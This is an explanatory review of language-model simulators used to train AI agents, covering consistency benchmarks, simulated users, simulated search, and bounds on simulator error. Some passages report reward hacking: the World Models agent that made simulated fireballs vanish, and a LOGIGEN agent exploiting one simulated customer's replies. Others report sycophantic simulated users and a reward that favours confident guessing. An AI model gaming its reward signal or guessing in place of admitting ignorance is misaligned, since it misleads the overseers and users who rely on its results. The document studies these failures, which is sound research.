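| WebShop | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

The Llama simulator's ratios were similar, at 0.98, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.76. Every ratio here is one average divided by another, so agents that succeed often count for more. Weighting each agent's ratio equally lowers the Qwen simulator's WebShop ratio from 0.67 to 0.59.

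The ratio measures how accurately the simulator represents the real environment as well as how consistent it is. A simulated shop that kept perfect track of invented products would score badly, because the agent would try to buy things that the real shop does not sell. A simulator could also contradict itself about objects the agent never uses and still score 1, but one that often lost track of objects the agent needed could hardly reach 0.96. The high ratios are therefore good evidence of consistency where it affects the task, while the low ratio for WebShop could be due to either inconsistency or inaccuracy.

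For some agents, the simulator's verdicts on task success were less reliable than the averages suggest. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed every simulated TextWorld quest, but only 76% of its action sequences worked when replayed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern in SciWorld, succeeding in 46% of simulated tasks but 58% of replays. If these verdicts were used as rewards, Gemini would be rewarded for some failed attempts, and Claude would receive no reward for some successful ones.

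### Which simulators and agents do well

The amount of data a simulator needs depends on how varied the environment is. Accuracy on ALFWorld, SciWorld and TextWorld levelled off at about 20,000 trajectories. On WebShop it kept improving up to about 70,000, and on StableToolBench it was still rising at 160,000 samples. Model size mattered less in the structured environments, where a model with 1.5 billion parameters was nearly as good as one with 7 billion. Larger models did clearly better on shopping and web tools.

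The ALFWorld simulators generalized beyond the rooms in their training data. The Qwen simulator's ratio was 0.94 with rearranged rooms and 0.96 with new types of room. Training one simulator on several environments also helped when data was scarce. With 1,000 trajectories per environment, joint training raised accuracy most on TextWorld and WebShop, but lowered it on StableToolBench, whose single calls have little in common with the other environments.

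Consistency also depends on the agent. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of the seven, had ratios of 0.70 in SciWorld and 0.71 in TextWorld. *From Word to World* attributes this to odd actions that rarely appear in GPT-4o's recordings, so the simulator has to respond to situations that weren't in its training data. This would be a problem for reinforcement learning, because an untrained agent also takes many odd actions.

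The paper also claims that stronger agents reliably exceed 90%, which its results do not support. On WebShop, the ratio was 0.58 for GPT-4.1, 0.61 for GPT-5 and 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o-mini's ratio was only 0.16, but that means little because its replay success rate of 0.97% is consistent with a single success in 103 attempts.

### Why step accuracies do not multiply

When rollouts from the Qwen simulator on WebShop were replayed, 20% succeeded, compared with about 3% estimated from the accuracy of its individual replies. Those replies were exactly right 79% of the time, so the method that gave 0.6% for GPT-4 would leave about 10% of ten-step rollouts free of errors (0.79¹⁰ ≈ 0.095). The 3% estimate assumes that only these error-free rollouts could succeed when replayed, and that they would do so at the agents' usual rate of 30%.

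One reason is that many errors do not change what the agent does. A results page with two products in the wrong order fails an exact match, but the agent can still click on the right one. The replay sends only the agent's actions to the real shop, so these errors do not affect it.

The agent can also recover from errors. If the simulator returns poor search results, the agent can search again, and the new search will usually work in the real shop as well. Multiplying per-step accuracies leaves out this recovery because it counts a rollout as ruined after its first error.

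The calculation further assumes that errors are independent, when they are likely to cluster. Inventing a page of search results is much harder than confirming a purchase, and some products are easier to simulate than others. If the average accuracy per step is p, then whatever the pattern of errors, the share of n-step rollouts without any error lies between

1 − n(1 − p) and p

with zero as the minimum. The upper limit applies when all the errors fall in the same few rollouts, and the lower limit when they are spread out so that no rollout has more than one. For ten steps on WebShop, the share could be anything from 0% to 79%. For ten steps on ALFWorld, it must be at least 98.7%, so there the accuracy per step really does tell us that most rollouts are sound.

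Multiplying single-step accuracies can also overestimate accuracy over a full rollout. The researchers measured accuracy on real histories, but in a rollout the simulator continues from its own text, including its mistakes. They estimate that in about 5% of WebShop cases, the simulator eventually broke down in a long rollout and repeated the instruction with garbled separators. In about another 10%, it cut off the list of available buttons, which left the agent with nothing to click. On ALFWorld, it put an object in the wrong place only about 0.5% of the time.

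### Whether these simulators help agents

*From Word to World* also tests three practical uses. In the first, an agent in the real WebShop used the simulator to predict the result of checking out, and completed the purchase only if the prediction was success. All seven agents improved. With up to two checks per task, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose only from 61% to 62%. GPT-4-turbo did worse with four or ten checks than with two. Drift is less of a problem in this use because the simulator predicts one step from a real history.

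The researchers then fine-tuned agents on successful trajectories from either the simulator or the real environment. In SciWorld, 1,000 simulated trajectories worked as well as 1,000 real ones. Combining the two sets worked better, but doubled the amount of training data. The simulator labeled which trajectories were successful, and the data was useful even though some of those labels were wrong.

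In the last test, the agent itself learned to predict the environment's replies before it learned to act. This raised its final success rate after reinforcement learning in both ALFWorld and SciWorld, in line with Yu and colleagues' results. But the comparison agent skipped this stage, so part of the gain may have come from the extra training. None of the three tests trained an agent by reinforcement learning inside the simulator, where it could adapt to the simulator's errors over thousands of rollouts.

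### Keeping a database up to date

An office or customer service system has to record changes that the agent may not see. EnvSimBench tests this by giving a model the complete contents of a small database, a tool call and the code that carries it out. The model must predict the tool's reply and list every change to the database. Liu and colleagues ran the code to get the correct answers, so the test needs no judge model. It has 400 steps from 167 environments, and 100 of the steps leave the database unchanged.

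In a test of seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the models predicted the resulting database correctly 99% to 100% of the time when a step changed nothing. When a step changed something, their accuracy fell to between 10% and 23%. Turning on reasoning modes raised this only slightly, to between 19% and 25%.

A larger set of 1,300 steps, with 100 for each number of changes, shows the decline more precisely. The ranges below cover the seven models.

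| Changes to the database | Reply correct | Database correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57–69% | 98–100% |
| 1 | 27–95% | 53–81% |
| 2 | 33–93% | 22–39% |
| 3 | 24–100% | 0–30% |
| 5 | 27–87% | 1–6% |
| 7 | 11–89% | 6–24% |
| 12 | 23–56% | 0–10% |

Accuracy recovers somewhat at seven changes. Liu and colleagues traced a similar recovery in the original set to steps that repeat one simple change, such as blocking each date in a holiday rental's calendar. Ten identical changes are easier than five different ones across several records.

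The replies were often right when the database was wrong. For four of the models, 50% to 64% of the failures on steps with three or more changes came with a fully correct reply. An agent would have no sign that anything had gone wrong until it looked up the affected record.

Models tended to update the obvious fields but miss the side effects. In one example, the agent returned a piece of equipment, which should have changed four fields and added an entry to a log. GPT-5.4 got all four fields right but gave the log entry the wrong identifier. DeepSeek-V3.2 missed one field and omitted the log entry.

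Other errors came from assumptions about how such systems usually work. GPT-5.4, Gemini and GLM-5 rejected three valid wildlife sightings, claiming that latitudes such as 38.75 were invalid. DeepSeek rejected the same sightings as duplicates entered within a minute of each other, although they were more than 11 days apart. DeepSeek also refused to complete a task, saying it was "already completed", although the database listed it as "in progress" and the model's prompt included that status.

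Exact scoring makes some of these results look worse than they are. When a tool verified a one-time password, the database recorded the time, which a model cannot predict without a clock. Qwen3.5 identified all five fields that should change but was 34 seconds off on the time, so its answer counted as wrong. Values like this appear in 23% to 28% of the failures on steps with three or more changes. Even if all of those failures counted as correct, GPT-5.4's accuracy on such steps would rise from 19% to at most 42%.

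How much a missed change matters also depends on the simulator's design. If a program stores the changes the model lists, a missing log entry stays missing. If the simulator keeps only text, there is no stored log, and the model might still infer from the history that the return should be included when the agent asks to see the log. EnvSimBench does not measure how often this would happen, because it tests single steps from a correct starting point.

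Specialised training improved accuracy on easier steps. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 6,230 steps from other environments, got 58% of databases right on steps with one or two changes, compared with 50% for the best general model. On steps with five changes, the fine-tuned model got 2% right.

### Giving the simulator more to work with

The most direct way to settle hidden facts is to write them all into the simulator's prompt at the start. In *From Word to World*, the ALFWorld simulator's prompt listed the contents of every cupboard, drawer and appliance, and the agent could not see this list.

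It is hard to say how much the list helped, because the researchers did not run ALFWorld without it. The TextWorld simulator had no such description and still reached a ratio of 0.92. The SciWorld descriptions were also imperfect. In the paper's example, the agent has to find tin in the kitchen, but the kitchen's entry repeats the bathroom's contents. EnvSimBench shows that a complete description is not enough, since its models were given the whole database and still failed to update it.

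When a shop is too large to describe in full to the simulator, a rollout can begin with real search results instead. In WebShop, this raised the consistency ratio with GPT-4o as the agent from 56% to nearly 100%. The increase suggests that the simulator's main problem there was made-up products, since real results at the start would not prevent errors in tracking later changes. The paper reports the result in a single sentence and gives no figures for other agents. The method requires the real search engine, but only for the first part of each rollout.

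Training the simulator on trajectories from several agents is meant to prepare it for unusual behaviour. In SciWorld, the researchers compared a simulator trained on 4,000 GPT-4o trajectories with one trained on 1,000 from each of four agents. For four other agents that neither simulator was trained on, the average ratio was 0.83 with the first simulator and 0.91 with the second. Most of the gain came from GPT-4o-mini, whose ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 0.92 to 0.82.

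| Average over the four unseen agents | Trained on GPT-4o only | Trained on four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the simulator | 25.9% | 43.5% |
| Success when replayed | 33.3% | 33.7% |

The share of replays that succeeded barely changed. The average ratio improved because GPT-4o-mini rarely succeeds, so a few more successes raise its ratio sharply. The second simulator's success rate was also too high, almost ten percentage points above the replay rate, whereas the first's had been too low. Varied training data is still sensible, but this experiment gives only weak evidence that it makes a simulator more consistent.

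### Letting code hold the state

A program can store the state so that the language model does not have to reconstruct it. In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used language models to write 1,000 such programs before any agent started training. Each program has a database and tools that read and change it. If an agent cancels a booking, the tool changes a row in the database, and every later lookup of the booking reads that row.

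Starting from a short description of an application, such as an online shop, a language model writes ten tasks that a user might want done. It then designs a database that can support those tasks and fills it with sample records. Next it writes the tools, and finally a program for each task that checks the agent's work by comparing the database before and after. If any generated code fails to run, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to five times.

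The finished environments have about 19 database tables, 35 tools and 2,000 lines of code on average. Writing them with GPT-5 cost about $57 per 100 environments. After that, a tool call needs only a database operation. The developers can also run many separate copies of an environment and reset each to exactly the same state, so a mug doesn't move between rollouts of the same task.

Code that runs is not always correct. To limit costs, Wang and colleagues accepted an error rate of up to 10% at each stage of generation. A tool might fail to update a record, or a checking program might reject a valid solution, so a language model still makes the final decision about success, using both the transcript and the results of the checks. It can also attribute a failure to the environment, so that a broken tool does not count against the agent. However, a mistake in the code is consistent, so a program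 with the wrong refund rule applies that rule in every rollout.

The main drawback is limited flexibility. Wang and colleagues chose applications built around stored records and left out sites that mainly provide content, such as news sites and wikis. Every task must be possible through tool calls, without clicking through pages, and the agent always starts out logged in. The model creates only the tables and tools that the ten tasks require. An agent that tries something else, such as asking the airline for a written apology, has no tool for it.

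In their survey of agent environments, Li and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between the reliability of code and the unlimited variety that a neural model can generate, and they name hybrids of the two as a direction for research. Zuo and colleagues built a simple hybrid, a search simulator in which a language model writes web pages from a table of facts that stays fixed during a rollout. In a simulated office or online shop, the facts change, so a hybrid would need code to make the changes as well as store them. Otherwise, the database would preserve the kind of incomplete updates that models made in EnvSimBench.

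## Whether the simulated world is true to the real one

A consistent simulator can still apply the wrong rules, and what counts as wrong depends on what it was supposed to match.

### Three standards of truth

A simulator's reply can match its written specification, a particular real system, or facts about the world. Suppose the simulator's prompt describes an airline that refunds basic economy tickets for 24 hours after purchase. If the simulator refuses a refund on the third day, its reply matches the specification but may still differ from that of the airline's actual booking system, which might return a numbered error code that isn't in the prompt. Facts about the world are the same for every airline. For example, 11 May 2026 is a Monday, and Denver is an hour behind Chicago.

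These standards can conflict. An experimenter who sets the boiling point of water to 50 °C wants the simulator to follow that specification rather than the facts. Real search engines return some pages with errors, so a simulated one that returned only accurate pages would be unrealistic, and an agent trained with it would get no practice with unreliable sources.

Each standard also requires different evidence. Anyone can check a reply against the prompt or against general facts, but checking it against a particular system requires access to that system or recordings of it.

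Simulated worlds fall into four kinds, depending on whether they are true and whether they are consistent. In this table, "true" means matching the real airline's system, and the lessons listed are predictions.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistent** | The system refuses every refund after 24 hours, as the real one does. The agent learns to check the purchase date, and learns the right limit. | The system grants every refund within a week. The agent learns to check the purchase date, but learns the wrong limit. |
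| **Inconsistent** | A cancelled booking is active again at the next lookup. Either record could be real. The agent learns that its actions may not last, and wastes time checking them. | The limit is a day in one reply and a week in the next, and neither is the airline's. The agent learns to keep asking until it gets the answer it wants. |

### Where false replies come from

The simplest source of error is private data, which the model has to make up. An invented date of birth does little harm, because the agent would have to look up the real one anyway. Invented products do more harm, as the WebShop replays showed. Such inventions get worse when the agent takes unfamiliar actions. Li, Wang and colleagues call this "hallucination drift" and consider it unsolved for simulators that write free text.

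Language models also copy common misconceptions. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. The researchers expected this of models that learn by imitating text, and recommended training with other objectives. General models such as o4-mini have since had such training, so the 2021 scores are weak evidence of how often these models repeat misconceptions. But fine-tuning a simulator on recorded web pages again trains it to imitate text. That is appropriate for simulating the web, where the agent will encounter misconceptions. It would be a mistake for a simulated kitchen, because the simulator would make food behave according to popular misconceptions about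 cooking.

Stories may be another source, because people are more likely to write about a bold plan that worked. If a fraction p of such plans succeed, and successes are w times as likely to end up in writing, the success rate in text is

wp / (wp + 1 − p)

With p = 10% and w = 10, this is 53%. A model trained on such text would make bold plans look far safer than they are. This is a conjecture, and it applies more to simulators that narrate events than to those that return database records.

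Finally, most general models have been trained as helpful assistants, so they may be too accommodating when they simulate the world. This may be another reason for WebWorld's overly optimistic predictions, but the effect is easier to see when the model simulates a person.

### Simulated users

A person who asks an assistant for help usually gives incomplete information, keeps to their goal and ends the conversation once they reach it. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models behave this way when playing the user. They compared UserLM-8b, which they trained for the role, with models instructed to play it.

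Naous and colleagues trained UserLM-8b on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o summarised what each user wanted, and UserLM-8b learned to write the user's next message from that summary and the conversation so far, and to recognise when to end the conversation. They started from a model with no assistant training because starting from an assistant gave worse results.

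In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it did not know and asked the user for the answer. A user who needs to ask should not supply the answer, but GPT-4o, playing the user, tried to in about 61% of conversations. In another test, the assistant failed to answer a question and suggested a different topic. GPT-4o dropped its question and accepted the new topic in about 29% of cases. Naous and colleagues suggest that this comes from sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to please whoever they are talking to, but they did not test that explanation.

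They then had GPT-4o, as the assistant, help each simulated user with 65 mathematics and programming tasks.

| Simulated user | Does not answer its own question | Keeps to its request | Detector's estimate that a human wrote its messages | Assistant's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 80% | 89% | 0% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 39% | 71% | 3% | 74.6% |
| UserLM-8b | 94% | 95% | 80% | 57.4% |

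The same assistant scored 57.4% with UserLM-8b as the simulated user, 17 points lower than with GPT-4o. Li, Wang and colleagues cite this as evidence that assistant models prompted to play users systematically overestimate agents' ability. This is plausible because the prompted users stated their requests clearly and rarely changed them. But the experiment did not include real people doing the same tasks, so it does not establish that 57.4% is closer to the score the assistant would get with real users. UserLM-8b also added demands that were not in the original task in 44% of cases, such as a name for a function or a ban on certain built-in commands. Real users do this too, but perhaps less often. Li, Wang and colleagues warn that researchers usually check simulated users against other simulations.

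The paper's results support the conclusion that a more capable assistant is not necessarily a better simulated user. GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o-mini on three of the six measures of user behaviour and worse on the other three, and two sizes of Llama also did better on three measures each. These results do not support the abstract's stronger claim that better assistants make worse simulated users.

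Newer models still sound like AI when they play users. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's messages scored 32% on the same detector of AI-written text at the start of a conversation and 1% by the end. The score for USP, a model trained to play users, fell from 56% to 23%. A simulated user that sounds like an AI is not necessarily easier to serve, so these scores do not show whether newer models still overestimate how well agents perform.

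Simulated people may also know too much. A tutoring agent, for example, needs practice with students who make mistakes, but *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* (2025) found that models struggle to play students who are weak at mathematics. An agent trained with these simulated students could earn high rewards for poor explanations, since the students would solve the problems anyway.

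These faults are separate from the way a simulated person can change with the treatment, and holding the person's traits constant in the prompt would not remove them. They also limit what we can conclude from Simia's customer service results, because its training and its test both used simulated customers. There is some evidence that training with simulated users carries over to real ones. Li, Wang and colleagues report that the gains of agents trained with UserRL, a 2025 system, were confirmed in tests with people.

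### Replacing the search engine

Search is a good test of whether it matters that a simulated world is true to the real one, because a search agent's job is to find facts. *ZeroSearch* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained search agents with a language model in place of Google, then tested them with Google.

To build the simulator, they recorded a language model using the real search engine. A judge model then labeled each returned document "useful" if it contained enough information to answer the query and "noisy" if it didn't. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters to generate either kind of document, depending on one word in the prompt. The simulator writes five documents of about 30 words each for every query.

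The proportion of noisy documents rises during training. At step i of m, the probability of noisy documents is

pᵢ = p_s + (p_e − p_s) · (4^(i/m) − 1) / 3

where p_s and p_e are the starting and final probabilities. For agents with 7 billion parameters, these were 0 and 75%. Halfway through training the probability was therefore 25%, and most of the increase came in the second half. The agent's reward measured how many words its answer shared with the correct one, with a penalty for extra words.

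The table shows each agent's average score on seven sets of factual questions. Every agent was based on Qwen2.5-3B and used Google during the test.

| Source of documents during training | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 8.8% |
| Prompted simulator, 14 billion parameters | 31.5% |
| Fine-tuned simulator, 3 billion | 30.5% |
| Fine-tuned simulator, 7 billion | 33.5% |
| Fine-tuned simulator, 14 billion | 34.5% |
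| Google | 32.8% |

With the largest simulator, ZeroSearch beat training with Google by 0.5 to 3.6 points for all six agents Sun and colleagues tested. These leads are small. Most of the scores are multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 questions per set, and each average would then have a standard error of about one point. The results are good evidence that the simulator was about as useful as Google, but only weak evidence that it was better. Sun and colleagues estimate that 64,000 searches would cost $587 through a commercial service, compared with $18 to $71 in computing for the simulator.

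They credit part of the success to the gradual increase in difficulty. When they fixed the probability of noisy documents at 50%, the score fell from 34.5% to 32.6%. But this also raised the amount of noise, because the gradual schedule for this agent never went above 25% and averaged about 10%, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the order mattered.

ZeroSearch is also a less direct test of false content than it appears. The simulator's prompt contains the question and its correct answer, so a useful document can give the right answer even if the simulator could not have produced it unaided. The facts around that answer can still be wrong. When the agent searched for the runner-up in the 2018 Tour de France, a useful document correctly named Tom Dumoulin but put Geraint Thomas, who won the race, third. Another dated the sequel to *The Alienist* to 1994, the year the original novel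 came out.

The noisy documents are often true. One describes *The Alienist* as a 1994 novel by Caleb Carr set in New York, which is correct but does not help an agent that needs the name of the sequel. The schedule controls whether documents contain the answer, but not whether they are accurate. An agent can learn to search again when the results are unhelpful, but it gets much less practice at rejecting a document that presents a wrong answer as fact.

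The reward also encourages guessing. "I don't know" shares no words with the correct answer and earns nothing, so the agent does better to guess from memory when every document is useless. Guessing raises test scores, but in real use a wrong guess can be worse than no answer.

### Later tests of simulated search

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *SearchGym* that ZeroSearch is often inadequate for questions that take many steps. Their alternative is a fictional world that stays the same throughout training. A program created about 3,600 people, places and organisations with relationships between them, and a language model wrote a page about each. Agents searched these pages with an ordinary search engine. To make sure agents could find the answers, Zhang and colleagues kept a link between two pages only if at least 5 of 15 test queries found the second page.

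SearchGym trained agents on about 41,000 questions about a simulated world and tested them on questions about the real one. The best Qwen2.5-7B agent averaged 58.6% on seven question sets, using a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. ASearcher, an agent of the same size that trained on the live web, averaged 54.6%. With live search, the SearchGym agent also beat ASearcher on two harder benchmarks, scoring 42.7% to 38.8% on GAIA (a difference of only four questions out of 103) and 49% to 32% on xbench-DeepSearch. A version that started from an instruction-tuned model averaged only 46.5% on the seven sets.

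In the same tests, ZeroSearch averaged 39.9%. Agents trained on real Wikipedia pages averaged 39.7% with GRPO, the algorithm SearchGym also used, and 52.6% with PPO. Whether ZeroSearch matches real search may therefore depend on which training algorithm the comparison uses.

Zhang and colleagues also claim an 80% relative improvement over ZeroSearch with a small Llama model, but that comparison is unfair. The ZeroSearch scores are identical to those in the ZeroSearch paper, which required an exact match with the correct answer, while the SearchGym scores come from a judge model that accepts different wording.

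Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SSRL*, removed the separate simulator. Their agent writes a query, then writes the search results itself from memory, and earns a reward if its final answer is correct. They report that this worked better than ZeroSearch and that the agents could use a real search engine afterwards. This is further evidence that an agent can learn to search without real documents. It also raises doubts about the benchmarks, because if an agent can improve its score without outside information, some of the improvement must come from better use of its own memory.

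*DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) tested how search agents respond to false documents, without training them. Its simulator separately controls whether a document looks trustworthy, whether it is relevant and whether its claims are correct. The study ran 12 agents on 400 questions under seven conditions. The agents answered many questions about Wikipedia topics correctly even when every document was false, because they relied on memory. Several open-weight agents also answered confidently when the sources had obvious warning signs, such as a web address from a list of known fake news sites.

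Rousseau and colleagues' scoring offers one way to reward caution. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. Declining to answer earns 1 − ρ, where ρ is the share of documents that were trustworthy, multiplied by the share that were relevant and the share that were correct. If all the documents were trustworthy and relevant but half were false, declining would earn 0.5. Rousseau and colleagues use this score only for evaluation, but a developer could also use it as a reward, since the developer would know which documents the simulator made false.

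### Whether false content matters for learning a procedure

SearchGym makes a good case that a simulated world often does not need to match the real one. Every person and place in its world was invented, yet the agents learned to break questions into parts, choose which pages to open and combine what they found. These skills also worked on real pages. Qwen-AgentWorld's fictional worlds gave a similar result.

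An agent can even learn less well from a real environment than from a fictional one. If the correct answer to a question has changed since someone copied the documents, the agent loses reward for reading them correctly. Zhang and colleagues blame such mismatches for the collapse of an earlier agent's training on Wikipedia, although the success of the PPO version suggests that the algorithm also contributed. In SearchGym, the documents and the reward always agree, which may matter more for learning to search than whether either is true of the real world.

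The counterargument is that a procedure also contains facts about the world, such as how reliable documents are. Suppose an agent's memory is right 70% of the time and a document contradicts it. If errors in memory and in documents are independent, the agent should believe the document only if documents are right more than 70% of the time. In a simulator where documents are right 95% of the time, the agent learns to trust them. If real documents are right only 60% of the time, that habit makes its answers less accurate than if it relied on memory alone.

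If most errors in the simulator disappear when the agent tries again, the agent learns to respond to errors by repeating the action, which in a real payment system might charge the customer twice. Simia's unusually informative error messages could also leave an agent with little practice at working out what went wrong.

So the names and numbers in a simulated world can often be false without harm, while its costs, error rates and reliability need to be realistic. A method called BehR, which Li, Wang and colleagues describe, measures whether a false detail matters by its effect on an agent's next action. It takes a fixed agent and the action a that came next in a real recording, and scores the simulated reply ô against the real reply o:

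R = −|log π(a | h, ô) − log π(a | h, o)|

Here h is the history before the reply. Suppose the agent would refuse a refund with probability 0.9 after reading the real record. If the simulated record has the wrong flight number and the probability stays at 0.9, the score is 0, the best possible. If it has the wrong fare class and the probability drops to 0.3, the score is −1.1. Training a simulator on this score reportedly improved its consistency over whole tasks without making individual replies less accurate. The score requires real recordings and covers only the recorded agent's next action. If a wrong flight number matters ten steps later, when the customer asks which gate to go to, the score will not reflect it.

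## What agents learn from the simulator's errors

A simulator error does the most damage when it makes a bad policy look good, because training then favours that policy. The possible damage depends on the size of the errors, the length of the task and how strongly training optimises for reward.

### How far simulated and real value can differ

The value V of a policy is the total reward it can expect, with each later step discounted by γ. V̂ is the same policy's value in the simulator. A result called the simulation lemma limits the difference between them. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, the version that Lobel and Parr (2024) give in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* is equivalent to

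|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_P/(1 − γ)²

As in DreamGym's guarantee, ε_R is the largest error in the reward for one step, and ε_P is the largest error in the probabilities of what happens next. The lemma holds for every policy and every starting state, and in a text environment the state can be the whole history. DreamGym's guarantee uses a looser version of the lemma, in which the transition term is twice as large.

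Suppose the rewards are off by at most 0.02 and the transition probabilities by at most 0.01. With γ = 0.9, the reward term is 0.02/0.1 = 0.2 and the transition term is 0.9 × 0.01/0.01 = 0.9. The simulated value is therefore within 1.1 of the real one, on a scale that goes up to 10.

| γ | Largest possible value | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
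| 0.99 | 100 | 101 | 50.8 |

The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that count, which is 10 in the first row and 100 in the second. A wrong reward adds an error of at most ε_R at each of these steps, so the total error grows in proportion to the number of steps. A wrong transition can happen at any step and can leave the agent in a state where it earns nothing for the rest of the task, so the possible error grows with the square of the number of steps.

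In the second row, the lemma allows an error larger than the largest possible value, so it guarantees nothing. Lobel and Parr trace this to the usual proof, which lets a further ε_P of the probability go wrong at every step, even after the total has passed 100%. They instead track how much the real and simulated distributions still overlap after t steps, which is at least (1 − ε_P)ᵗ. This gives

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_P))

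No tighter bound is possible from the same two error limits, because some environments reach it exactly. In one example, the real environment gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, while the simulator gives 1 − ε_R and has a probability ε_P at each step of moving to a state that gives no reward. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that progress has to come from how developers train simulators, and proposes a minimax objective, which minimises the worst-case error.

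When an agent trains in the simulator, the policy it learns can be worse than the best one by up to twice the bound on the simulator's error in valuing a single policy. This is because the simulator can undervalue the best policy by the full bound and overvalue a worse one by the same amount, which leads the agent to learn the worse policy.

Developers cannot measure the largest error over all possible histories, so they usually report an average over recordings. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the lemma that uses this average and adds a term for how far the new policy diverges from the one that produced the recordings. Training increases this divergence, so a simulator that was accurate on GPT-4o's actions may be much less accurate on an agent's actions after a thousand training steps.

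### Why optimisation makes errors worse

Suppose a customer service agent can handle a complaint in ten ways. In reality, one works 60% of the time and the other nine each work 50%. The simulator overstates or understates each success rate by 20 percentage points, with equal probability. If the agent chose at random, its simulated success rate would match its real one on average, because the errors cancel.

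An agent trained to maximise reward chooses the action with the highest simulated success rate. Half the time, the simulator rates the best action at 80% instead of its true 60%, and the agent chooses it. The rest of the time, the simulator rates it at 40% and almost certainly rates at least one of the other nine at 70% instead of 50%, so the agent chooses one of those. The agent's average success rate is about 75% in the simulator but 55% in the real environment. The simulator is unbiased across all ten actions, but it overestimates the chosen action's success rate by 20 points.

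More practice in the same simulator does not correct what an agent learns from the simulator's errors, because these errors are the same in every rollout and do not average out as a judge's random mistakes do. An agent that can choose from more actions also has more chances to find one that the simulator overrates, and an agent that writes free text can choose from an enormous number.

### The agent that stopped the fireballs

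The best-known example predates language model simulators. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) trained an agent inside a neural network's imitation of a scene from the video game Doom. Monsters throw fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100. The network learned from 10,000 rollouts of an agent that moved at random. It predicted a compressed version of the next frame and whether the agent died.

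In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing during some rollouts. When a fireball began to form, the agent could make it disappear by moving in a certain way. Neither trick worked in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually fails because it visits states unlike those in the training data, and the model is wrong about these unfamiliar states.

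Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the network's predictions more random, reduced the problem. The table shows the average score after training at each temperature.

| Temperature | Score in the simulated game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random actions, no training | – | 210 |

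The two agents with nearly perfect simulated scores did slightly worse in the real game than random actions. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired whatever the agent did, so it needed no trick to survive and got no practice at dodging. At 1.15, the simulated game was harder than the real one, and the agent's real score was well above the 750 that counts as solving the task. The simulated scores alone would not have shown that 1.15 was the best setting, since they fall as the temperature rises.

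The agent received the network's internal state as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to seeing the game engine's memory. This gave it an advantage over an agent in a language model's simulation, which normally sees only the text.

### Rising rewards with simulated users

The closest parallel with a language model comes from *LOGIGEN* (2026), a system for training customer service agents. In each environment, ordinary code runs the database, and a program computes the reward by comparing the database with the correct final state. The language model simulates only the customer. The agent therefore cannot earn reward by persuading a judge, but it can influence what the customer says.

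The experiment trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen agent with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, at a temperature of 0.1 for one and 1.0 for the other. The agent trained at 0.1 earned higher rewards and learned faster. But its score on retail tasks with GPT-4.1 as the customer peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply, while its score with DeepSeek stayed high. The agent trained at 1.0 earned less reward but eventually did better with GPT-4.1.

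*LOGIGEN* attributes the decline to phrasing that drew hints or favourable replies specifically from DeepSeek. The score curves fit this explanation, but they would look the same if the agent had become worse at understanding customers who phrase things differently. The test customers were also language models, so the experiment shows overfitting to one simulator but doesn't measure the effect on real people.

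Success early in training does not rule out a later decline. Li, Inan and colleagues found that simulated office practice worked about as well as real practice, but their agents trained for only 64 steps. The step counts of the two experiments aren't directly comparable, because a step involves a different amount of practice in each.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested their agents on people. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen assistant with different simulated users, keeping the judges and the training algorithm the same. The simulated user was either a general model prompted to play the role or a model similar to UserLM-8b, fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat.

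The assistant trained with the role-playing model earned higher rewards from its simulated conversations. But in a study with 283 people, it won only 50.6% of comparisons with the original assistant, which is no better than chance. This is strong evidence that simulated reward can rise while real performance does not improve. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of comparisons with the original assistant and 57.3% with the assistant trained with role-play.

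Suh and colleagues also compared the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult conversations from real users.

| Simulated user during training | Win rate against original assistant | Share of requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | – | 51.1% |
| Role-play from a stated goal | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-play after a real opening message | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-play with a persona, such as an impatient user | 61.3% | 57.7% |
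| Fine-tuned on real messages | 68.4% | 61.5% |

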